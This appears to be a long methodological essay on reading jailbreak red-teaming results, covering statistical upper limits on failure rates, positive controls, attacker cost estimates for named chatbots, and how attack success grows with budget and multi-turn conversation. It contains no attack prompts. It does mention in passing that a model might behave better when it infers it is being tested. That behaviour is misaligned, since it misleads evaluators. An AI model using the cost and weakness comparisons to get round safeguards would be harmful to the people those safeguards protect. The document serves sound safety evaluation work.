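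OpenAI similarly uses strategies from internal red-teaming in its multi-turn tests of GPT-5.6 and Astra, where automated attackers apply them and adjust to the target's answers. Cunningham and colleagues instead saved about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming and replayed them to compare new classifiers. Replaying takes little work, but a saved exchange can't adapt to a new defence. They used only exchanges from testers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, because a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising a tester's habits.

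When red-teamers' ideas seed the search, its results are no longer independent of the human red-teaming. Any jailbreak it finds is partly due to the red-teamers, and finding none may only show that their ideas didn't extend to other behaviours. One remedy is to seed 15 of PAIR's 30 streams, leave the other 15 unseeded and report the two groups separately.

In the reverse order, the search runs first and people follow up its near misses. This focuses scarce human hours where the target already looks weak. A tester can continue the conversation from a half-helpful reply. Reading the logs also reveals mistakes by the judge and refusals by the attacker model. Identifying near misses requires a judge that gives graded scores, since a yes-or-no judge can't mark them.

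When testers start from the search's near misses, their results depend on the search. They will tend to stay close to those near misses and may never try image input, which proved much easier to break in the Microsoft case. If they find nothing, the team has learned mainly that those near misses were hard to develop further. This may still be the best use of people for a team that wants to find and fix as many failures as possible. Running the search and the human testing in parallel is better suited to supporting a claim that the model is robust, because each can succeed or fail on its own.

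### Splitting the 40 hours

The team in the invented test can have some of both by keeping the search results sealed for the first part of the day. With five people working eight hours each, a sensible split would be:

| Hours per person | Total hours | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Attack a positive control |
| 4 | 20 | Look for one strategy that works on eight chosen behaviours, without seeing the search results |
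| 2 | 10 | Follow up the search's near misses and its two harmful replies |
| 1 | 5 | Repeat whatever worked, try it on other behaviours and write up the attempts |

The control hour shows whether these five people can break anything under these conditions. Some of the eight behaviours should come from outside the public lists, in case the developer has trained on those lists. The team should report the 20 sealed hours separately from the 10 follow-up hours, because only the sealed hours are independent of the search.

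This plan's bigger weakness is that no one works long enough. The four attacks that worked on all eight questions against Anthropic's last-generation classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. No one in the invented test works more than eight hours, and five people who each start from nothing may never find what one person would find in 40 hours. Against a chatbot with strong classifiers, two experienced testers with 20 hours each would probably be better, though the team would lose some variety of approach.

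More access can partly make up for less time. UK AISI found many of its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, and its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions. They were also specialists, so access alone doesn't explain their speed. Even so, showing the five testers why each attempt failed may be the easiest way to make their 40 hours more productive.

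## The view that a clean result limits the failure rate

A clean result may at least show that a model does not fail often. Kaur makes the fullest case for this in a July 2026 preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. The preprint accepts most of the recent criticism of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are close to worthless. A clean result rules out failure rates above a certain level, and a team can calculate that level before the test starts, while it can still make the test bigger. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and doctors have used it for decades.

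### The rule of three

A 1983 article for doctors by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discusses what to conclude when a complication has not happened yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of its examples. Radiologists give 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see in a scan, and none of them has a serious reaction. The true risk could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be very high.

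To put a number on this, suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n, which gives the "rule of three" its name. For the 167 patients, the limit is 1.8%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation for n above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations.

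The 95% means that if testers use this method many times, the limit will fall below the true failure rate in at most one test in twenty. The chance that the particular model they tested has a failure rate below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test.

The limit can be much higher than the rate people want to rule out. The old contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the 167 clean cases don't rule out a rate twelve times as high for the new one. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show with the same confidence that the new agent is no worse than the old one.

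### What counts as one trial

The same formula gives very different limits for the invented test, depending on what the testers count as a trial.

| Unit | Trials | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, if the search had broken none | 100 | 0 | 2.95% |
| Behaviour, counting the two that it broke | 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| Query, wrongly treated as independent | 9,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
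| Human tester | 5 | 0 | 45% |

The 6.2% comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. It is the failure rate at which a search of 100 behaviours would break two or fewer only 5% of the time. The two failures count even though neither recurred, because the limit is on how often the search gets any harmful reply. The testers could claim the 2.95% only for failures that recur, and only if they repeated each attack often enough to notice a recurring failure.

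The 0.03% limit is wrong because it counts every prompt as a trial. A clean search sends 90 prompts for each of the 100 behaviours, so this makes the limit about ninety times lower than counting each behaviour's search as one trial. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the prompts separately. PAIR's parallel streams aren't independent trials either. They share three styles of persuasion, so a target that resists those styles may resist all 90 prompts for the same reason.

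Five testers provide very little statistical evidence. If 45% of similar people could jailbreak the chatbot in eight hours, all five testers would still fail about one time in twenty. The short version of the rule gives 60% here because it is accurate only for larger samples. Lowering the limit from 45% to 5% would take 59 testers with no successes, and lowering it to 1% would take 299, or nearly 2,400 hours of work.

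The limit also doesn't depend on how good the testers are. Giving the 40 hours to two experienced people raises it to 78%, even though that might well be a harder test for a chatbot with strong classifiers. The 78% applies to experts with 20 hours each, while the 45% applies to whatever kind of people the first five were. A reader who saw only the two percentages would probably mistake the five-person test for the more demanding one.

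The testers also can't combine the limit for behaviours with the limit for people. The first applies to the share of requests of a certain kind that this search would get answered, and the second to the share of people of a certain kind who would succeed. Neither is the probability that somebody will jailbreak the chatbot after release, which could be close to 100% even if both rates are low, because so many people will try.

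Published results can be ambiguous in the same way. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts, only about half of the responses had the problem. The card does not give the total number of bad responses, so nobody can calculate how often a user would have received one.

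### Behaviours that fail together

Testing 100 behaviours may provide less information than 100 independent trials. A chatbot that refuses to write one phishing email will probably refuse to write the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the prompts in common datasets are often highly repetitive.

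Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of behaviours in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The correlation is 0 if the results in a group are independent, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the invented list, like JailbreakBench's, has ten categories of ten behaviours, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, which reduces the effective sample to about 53 and raises the limit for a clean search from 2.95% to about 5.5%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between categories, gives about 4.2% for the same figures. If the behaviours in each category always failed together, the test would be equivalent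 to ten trials and the limit would be 26%.

Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because without any failures they can't see whether failures tend to come in groups. They have to use a value from tests of other models or assume a pessimistic one.

Many tests use few prompts even before this correction. If every prompt counts as independent, a clean run on 40 prompts puts an upper limit of 7.2% on the failure rate. A clean run on 500 prompts, the top of the usual range according to Beyer and colleagues, lowers that limit to about 0.6%.

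### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't say how likely the model is to be safe. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a clean result would be if the model were unsafe with how probable it would be if the model were acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one, which may still fail occasionally. For n independent campaigns that all come back clean, the ratio is

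((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur works through some made-up rates, shown here for someone who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| q₁ | q₀ | Clean campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Chance of unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
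| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 50% |

The attacks in all four rows break 90% of unsafe models, so a leaderboard would rank them equally. But if an attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five clean campaigns with it provide slightly less evidence that a model is acceptable than one clean campaign with the more selective attack. Attacks can easily succeed against many acceptable models in practice. Some of the supposedly harmful prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed were harmless, and an acceptable model would answer those too.

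The comparison also depends on which two failure rates the testers choose. In the invented test, the search broke two behaviours out of 100. If the testers would accept a 5% failure rate but worry about 10%, this result is 50 times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the worrying one. If they would accept 0.5% but worry about 1%, the same result is about 2.4 times as likely at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one.

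This makes one of Kaur's headline findings less surprising, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The example uses 520 prompts and compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, and a run with one failure cuts them by about 7. Both results are reassuring, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. The preprint explains this, but a reader of the headline could easily suppose that the single failure is evidence for the higher rate and that the clean run outweighs it.

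### Why the test needs a positive control

If a search can't break anything, q₁ and q₀ are both zero, the ratio is 1, and a clean result provides no evidence of robustness. Testers therefore need to measure q₁ on a positive control. Kaur holds that nobody can weigh a clean result without this rate, and that developers almost never publish it.

A small control gives a rough estimate. If all five testers in the invented test broke the control, the rule of three in reverse would put the success rate of similar testers at 55% or more. With q₁ at 0.55 and q₀ at 0.1, one clean campaign would halve the odds that the model is unsafe. This assumes that the target, if unsafe, would be about as easy to break as the control. The target might also behave better than usual if it infers that it is being tested. Then q₁ would be lower for the target than for the control, and the clean result would reduce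 the odds by less than the formula gives.

Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀ instead, which is cautious because it makes the clean result look less informative.

The exponent n deserves more scrutiny than it gets in the preprint. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, five clean campaigns favour an acceptable model by about 59,000 to 1, which is hard to believe of any real test. The formula assumes that each new campaign has its own 90% chance of exposing an unsafe model. But an attack might always work on nine out of ten unsafe models and never on the tenth. Its q₁ would still be 0.9, but every campaign against that tenth model would come back clean, so the evidence could never exceed 9 to 1 however many campaigns the testers ran.

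Kaur asks for a different operator or random seed in each campaign, with nothing carried over from the last. A new seed is not enough for PAIR because the attacker model and its instructions stay the same, so the campaigns tend to miss the same weaknesses. Repeated runs on a single control would not reveal this problem. The testers would need several controls with different weaknesses, or several attacks that work in different ways.

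The limit also depends on what people believed before the test. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctors can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they know and report the whole range of uncertainty, because a single cautious limit can mislead.

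Background knowledge about jailbreaks tends to be less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, so anyone testing a similar system should expect that skilled people can break it. If five less skilled testers find no jailbreak in a day, that expectation shouldn't change much.

### Nobody draws attacks at random

Somebody wrote the list of behaviours or picked it from other lists, but all these calculations treat it as a random sample. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of requests therefore places no limit on failures in another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. A chatbot could refuse every request on the list but help with one type of fraud that the list leaves out. If real attackers ask only for that type of fraud, the failure rate is 0% in the test and 100% in use.

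Kaur compared two standard benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they weren't designed to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check.

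A representative list wouldn't remove the difficulty, because attackers adapt. The rate of a drug's side effects in a good sample of patients will usually hold for the next few thousand, because nobody is picking out the patients most vulnerable to them. But an attacker who finds out which two behaviours out of 100 the chatbot will help with can ask for those two every time. If someone publishes a reusable jailbreak, the failure rate among attackers could go from 2% to nearly 100% in a day without any change to the model. The limit is more useful for people who send harmful requests without trying very hard, because they are less likely to adapt to the model's weaknesses.

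### Can rates be compared across systems?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that differences in attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say that for a comparison to be sound, both rates must measure the same kind of thing and measure it accurately.

Their main example breaks the first condition. In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a new attack scored 89% and GCG 31%. The new attack drew 392 replies to each prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG drew only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also separates the choice of how many attempts to count from the accuracy of the judge, and does so for a wider range of attacks.

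The second condition fails when the list of behaviours doesn't match the harms the test is supposed to cover, or when the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on another.

Kaur agrees with the diagnosis but calls it qualitative, and replies that a test can support some claims if its designers work out which ones. A test that is far too small to compare two models can still be large enough to put an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If 299 prompts produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one, they need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

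The reply works for the upper limit. A developer who reports zero failures in 299 independent trials and claims a failure rate below 1% on requests of that kind isn't comparing rates, so the difficulty of comparing them doesn't arise. The developer still has to define "requests of that kind" and say what counted as a failure, as Chouldechova and colleagues ask. A narrow claim that specifies these would be consistent with both papers.

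The likelihood ratio depends on a comparison between two models, because testers measure q₁ on a positive control and use it to interpret the target's result. If the control received more attempts per behaviour, or if the judge was more accurate on the control's replies than on the target's, that q₁ is wrong for the same reasons that make a leaderboard misleading. Kaur recognises that the control's validity is an assumption but doesn't set out conditions for it. The two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparisons would serve well.

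### Rare failures

The rule of three is little help when the failures that matter are rare. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, will show no failures about 95% of the time. Even rarer failures can matter. A system that receives ten million harmful requests a year and fails on one in 100,000 gives harmful help 100 times a year.

Putting an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If each trial were a PAIR search with the default budget, the larger test would send the target 27 million queries. The testers would also need 300,000 substantially different requests, but the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

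The most serious harms also call for the strongest evidence. Kaur calculates how strong it must be by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. If the first is L times as bad as the second, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O before the test, a clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). For a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 clean trials, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000.

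Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum. With that many trials, if the failure rate being tested is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result reduces the odds that the model has that rate rather than half that rate by less than a factor of two. The preprint doesn't claim that models give help with biological or nuclear weapons this rarely, because hardly anyone has measured how often they do, but if they do give it this rarely, a longer list of trials won't help.

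A clean result from a more selective attack might limit the failure rate. One clean campaign with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000, because a skilled attacker can make a rare failure happen almost every time. To rely on this, though, the testers would have to show that their attack finds rare weaknesses by trying it on a control model that has one, not on an easy control like Vicuna.

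Kaur considers how well adaptive attacks perform on rare harms the most important open question for the whole argument. Until someone answers it, the preprint recommends that developers say when a harm may be too rare to test and name the other evidence they are relying on.

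## The view that a clean result sets a minimum cost for an attacker

An attacker who can keep trying cares less about how often a model fails than about how much effort it takes to make it fail once. Security engineers call this the work factor. They expect that someone can break almost any system with enough effort, so they ask whether a break would be worth the effort.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also want jailbreak tests to measure how much effort an attack takes. In their example, one model writes a defamatory article on the first attempt and another does so only on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts records a 100% attack success rate for both, although the second model took ten times the effort.

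A clean result shows that a known amount of effort was not enough to break the model. The rule of three uses that amount to estimate the minimum effort an attacker would need on average. Suppose each dollar, query or hour has the same small chance of producing a break. If testers spend E and break nothing, they can be 95% confident that a break takes at least E/3 on average. Spending $3,000 without a success would support a minimum average cost of $1,000. That minimum holds only for attackers who work the way the testers did, and others may need much less.

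### The FAR.AI study

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published dollar figures for four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) collects 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that can carry a harmful request on their own, and the rest modify or follow up an attack. The blocks combine into more than 100 million valid variants.

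Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 static attacks, meaning the text was fixed before the target replied. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer wrote the other 500. The team left adaptive attacks for a later edition because searching against a live target for every variant would have cost too much.

The variants had to elicit help with 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Without a jailbreak, and with ten tries at each request, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

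Running every variant on every request would have been too expensive, so each one went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The variant tries eight requests and goes on if it works on at least four.
2. It tries 24 new requests and goes on if it works on at least 12.
3. It tries all 72 requests in the domain. If it works on at least 54, or 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak.

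A variant may have to work on nearly every request to reach the 75% threshold, because FAR.AI's automated judge missed about 24% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cost an average of about $58 each for Grok and $278 each for Gemini, so the whole search cost roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Of the red-teamer's 500 variants, 385 worked on Grok and 231 worked on Gemini, so an attacker who knows what to combine would probably pay less.

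Neither set of variants produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues report the cost for both as more than $14,200. Different safeguards may explain the two results. Anthropic's API blocked every undisguised request to Fable 5 before the model could answer. OpenAI's API did so regularly only in biology and cyber, and in other areas the model itself made most of the refusals.

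The zeros also cover only universal jailbreaks. Franco's adaptive searches used a separate prompt for each request and got harmful replies from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests, though the model was tested without its full production safeguards. Timm and colleagues call their test a minimal standard, which a model can pass and still be vulnerable to attacks the test doesn't cover.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

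Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks doesn't work when there are none. For those cases the study uses a formula from one of its appendices, which describes an attacker who takes variants in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and gives a full test of 103 requests to any that works on at least half. A test of that size can usually tell a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first variant that passes. The expected cost is

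cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the average chance that a variant passes the eight-request screen, and V is the number of variants in the pool. W is the number of variants expected to pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker works through V / W variants before succeeding. R is a correction of at least 1 that raises the cost when the working variants are near-copies of each other.

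| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

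A single price per model hides large differences between domains. Random search found no jailbreaks in biology even on Grok, which was the cheapest model to break in every other domain.

The price also depends on how one counts jailbreaks. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, although cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four priced domains in the table. The $24 is probably money spent divided by jailbreaks found. If so, it falls whenever the search finds more jailbreaks, even near-copies, whereas R pushes the price back up.

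R may not belong in the formula. If an attacker draws variants at random, the number of tries before the first success depends on how many variants work, not on whether they resemble each other. The resemblance matters more to the developer, who can patch ten near-copies with one fix.

When no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues set W to 3 in that case, because zero successes in a pool of 1,000 is compatible with a rate that would produce three on average. An attacker would work through about 334 variants before finding one that works. If each variant received the full 103 requests, that would take about 34,400 queries, and a total of $14,200 would be about 41 cents per query.

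But an attacker who screens first wouldn't send 103 requests per variant. On a model where almost nothing passes the screen, nearly every variant takes only eight queries. That is about 2,700 queries in all, or about $1,100 at 41 cents each. Elsewhere in the study, screening cuts the cost on Gemini by a factor of six to eleven. The paper doesn't explain why the limit is still $14,200 for attackers who screen as well as those who don't, or why it is the same for every model when prices per query differ.

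If $1,100 is closer to what the formula should give, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are still well ahead of the other two, but their minimum would be about 19 times Grok's $58, not the "over a hundredfold" stated in the summary. The true cost could be far above either figure, since both are lower limits.

The study also overstates the limit by claiming 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. The calculation sets a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If three in every 1,000 variants worked, about 26% of attackers would find one among the first 100 they tried.

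### What the limit leaves out

A sample of 1,000 is very small compared with the 100 million variants it came from. Finding no successes in that sample is still consistent with a true success rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one.

The limit is weaker for each strategy. Timm and colleagues spread the random draws evenly over the 23 core strategies, so each got about 43 draws, and zero successes in 43 allows a success rate of up to 6.7%. A strategy that worked in one variant out of 20 would go undetected about 11% of the time. The red-teamer's 500 variants make it less likely that such a strategy was missed, but nobody can calculate how much less likely, because the red-teamer didn't choose them at random.

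The dollar figures cover only queries. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build, and that nobody closes the attacker's account. Someone who has to build the tools first will pay more than the limit suggests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't a market price.

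Someone with a better method may pay less. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, and a few hours of a specialist's time normally cost much less than $14,200. They had special access and tested the model before OpenAI's final fixes, but the example still shows why the minimum cost for random static attacks doesn't apply to attackers in general.

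The results date from June and July 2026 and will also become outdated; FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. Newer models aren't always more robust. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, although in biology the red-teamer's variants worked against Grok 4.3 but not Grok 4.5.

### Cost in computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacks in arithmetic operations instead of dollars. The number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware or on a provider's current prices. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens of text takes about 2 × N × L operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) for 250 tokens. For PAIR, they add up the operations used by the target, the attacker model and the judge.

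They then draw a risk-compute curve, which shows, for each query budget, the average compute spent per behaviour and the share of behaviours broken by that point. A steep curve means that an attacker can break many behaviours with little compute. They summarise the curve by the compute needed to break half the behaviours.

Their version of PAIR is much smaller than the original. It uses a 7-billion-parameter attacker that follows one line of revisions for at most ten queries. They ran it on 200 behaviours from HarmBench, ten times for each model, and compared it with an attack that picks at random from eight fixed templates. The models include four versions of the open model Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of its training.

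| Model | Computing for PAIR to break half (TFLOPs) | Broken by PAIR within ten queries | Computing for templates to break half (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 11.2 | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after stage one | infinite | 42% | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after stage two | 79.9 | 75% | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after stage three | 72.4 | 79% | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 |
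| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.3 | 98% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 44.8 | 75% | 24.5 |

The "infinite" entry could easily mislead. PAIR broke 42% of the behaviours on that version of Tulu 3, and its cost is infinite only because the search stopped after ten queries without reaching 50%. PAIR's default limit is 90 queries. On the same model, the templates broke about 50% of the behaviours within ten queries, so they received a finite cost of 52.4.

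The resources required are all small in practice. A PAIR run over the 200 behaviours took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or at most 18 seconds per behaviour. The figures are more useful for comparing models and attacks than for judging whether a criminal would have the resources to run an attack.

A minimum cost based on PAIR alone can be too high. The templates needed less computing than PAIR on all nine models, and about a third as much on the final version of Tulu 3. A sensible attacker would start with the templates, so the computing PAIR needed was never the minimum. A clean PAIR run likewise sets a minimum only for PAIR, because the testers may not have tried an attack that needs less.

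Averages over behaviours raise the same difficulty. On the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the templates needed about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest of the harm types, as for cybercrime, the lowest. An average across harm types therefore overstates the compute needed by an attacker who wants help with cybercrime.

The method overstates the compute needed by attackers who can recognise a useful answer themselves, because it includes the judge. Its formula also requires the number of parameters, which developers of the leading closed models generally keep secret. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters and left closed ones for later work.

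### Whether a small budget predicts a large one

Testers rarely have as much time and money as a determined attacker, so they often have to estimate from a small test what a larger budwould achieve. The simplest estimate assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever the request. After k attempts on each request, the share of requests jailbroken at least once should be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

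Feng and colleagues' trained attacker allows a rough check. It broke about half of the 159 requests on GPT-5.4 in one attempt. After ten attempts, 13 remained unbroken, though at that rate it should have broken practically all of them. Seven remained unbroken on Claude Haiku 4.5. The projection overestimated the attacker's success because some requests are much harder to break than others, and the hard ones make up a growing share of those left.

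Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker reports success per attempt, and the rate for getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. If every attempt had that same chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The experience with GPT-5.4 suggests that 76% is probably too high, but the rate after many attempts could still be far above 1.4%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

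A clean test is harder to extrapolate to more attempts because it gives no success rate to start from. If an attacker makes 90 independent attempts at each of 100 behaviours, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the whole test will come back clean 41% of the time. With 10,000 attempts at each behaviour, the same attacker would succeed on 63% of them. A model that can't be broken this way would also test clean, but the attacker would still succeed on none of the behaviours after 10,000 attempts at each.

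Even when a small test finds failures, the success rate may not keep rising with more queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried attacks optimised on a very small open model against Qwen3 8B. Success rose quickly over the first few queries, then levelled off at 15%. Extrapolating from the early rise would have greatly overstated the danger.

The ranking of two models can also reverse as the attacker's budget grows. With PAIR on a small budget, the ordinary Qwen3 4B was harder to break than the version with extra safety training. A team that stopped there would have picked the model that proved easier to break on a larger budget. After ten queries, PAIR had broken 98% of behaviours on the ordinary model and 75% on the version with extra safety training.

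An attacker with a larger budget can also hold longer conversations instead of making more attempts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests of 15 closed models by the network company Cisco. The attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, about 8%. Since rates changed in both directions, multiplying all the single-prompt scores by the same factor would not have corrected them.

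A team can still learn something from a small query budget if it records how the attack's cumulative success rate grows with each extra query. If the rate is still rising at the last query, the budget was probably too small, but if it has been flat for a long time, that is mildly reassuring, at least about more of the same attack.

### Forty hours without a break

In the invented test, five people worked for a total of 40 hours and broke nothing. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour, and m is the mean time to a break, the probability of a clean test is e^(−40/m). This probability is 0.05 when m = 40/3, so the mean time to a break would be at least 13 hours, with 95% confidence.

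That figure is hard to compare with the five hours for biological misuse that Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports from the UK AI Security Institute, because the institute's testers were specialists. The calculation for the invented test also assumes that testers learn nothing as they work. It gives every hour the same chance of success, so 40 people working an hour each are as likely to succeed as one person working a 40-hour week.

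Real jailbreaks often build on earlier attempts, and the four that fully beat Anthropic's last-generation classifiers took 27 hours on average. Learning from earlier attempts changes the minimum a great deal. The table compares a constant chance of success with one that rises in proportion to the hours a person has already spent.

| Chance of success per hour | Minimum mean time, five people with 8 hours each | Minimum mean time, one person with 40 hours |
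|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| Rises with experience | 9 hours | 20 hours |

If attackers improve with practice, the invented test supports a minimum of only 9 hours, because none of the five people worked long enough to become skilled. A clean result from one person working alone for 40 hours would support a minimum of 20 hours, but it would reflect only that person's abilities, and people's abilities vary widely.

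In Gray Swan's competition, 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and about 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every tester had had that same chance on each attempt, most would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average tester made more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, and some models were harder than others, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap.

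In a population like that, the mean time to a break is a poor guide to the threat, because most people may never succeed while a few succeed quickly and repeatedly. A group of five testers could easily include none of those few.

The minimum also applies only to a single attacker. Even if each attacker has a constant chance of success per hour and takes 13 hours on average, 100 people attacking at once would wait only about eight minutes on average for the first success.

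Shared tools then remove most of the work for everyone else. Someone can copy a universal jailbreak from a forum in minutes, even if the person who discovered it spent weeks on it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Like Anthropic's own draft scale, it scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately. The 40 hours of testing are evidence only about discovery, not about how easily others could use a jailbreak once someone has found it. New tools can also shorten the next discovery.

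## The view that only adaptive attack shows robustness

The minimum effort that testers find necessary to jailbreak a model applies only to attackers who use the same methods, and real attackers have no reason to do so. Someone who wants harmful help can study a chatbot's safeguards first and then choose an attack suited to those safeguards. Some security researchers therefore think that surviving attacks chosen in advance proves very little about a model's robustness.

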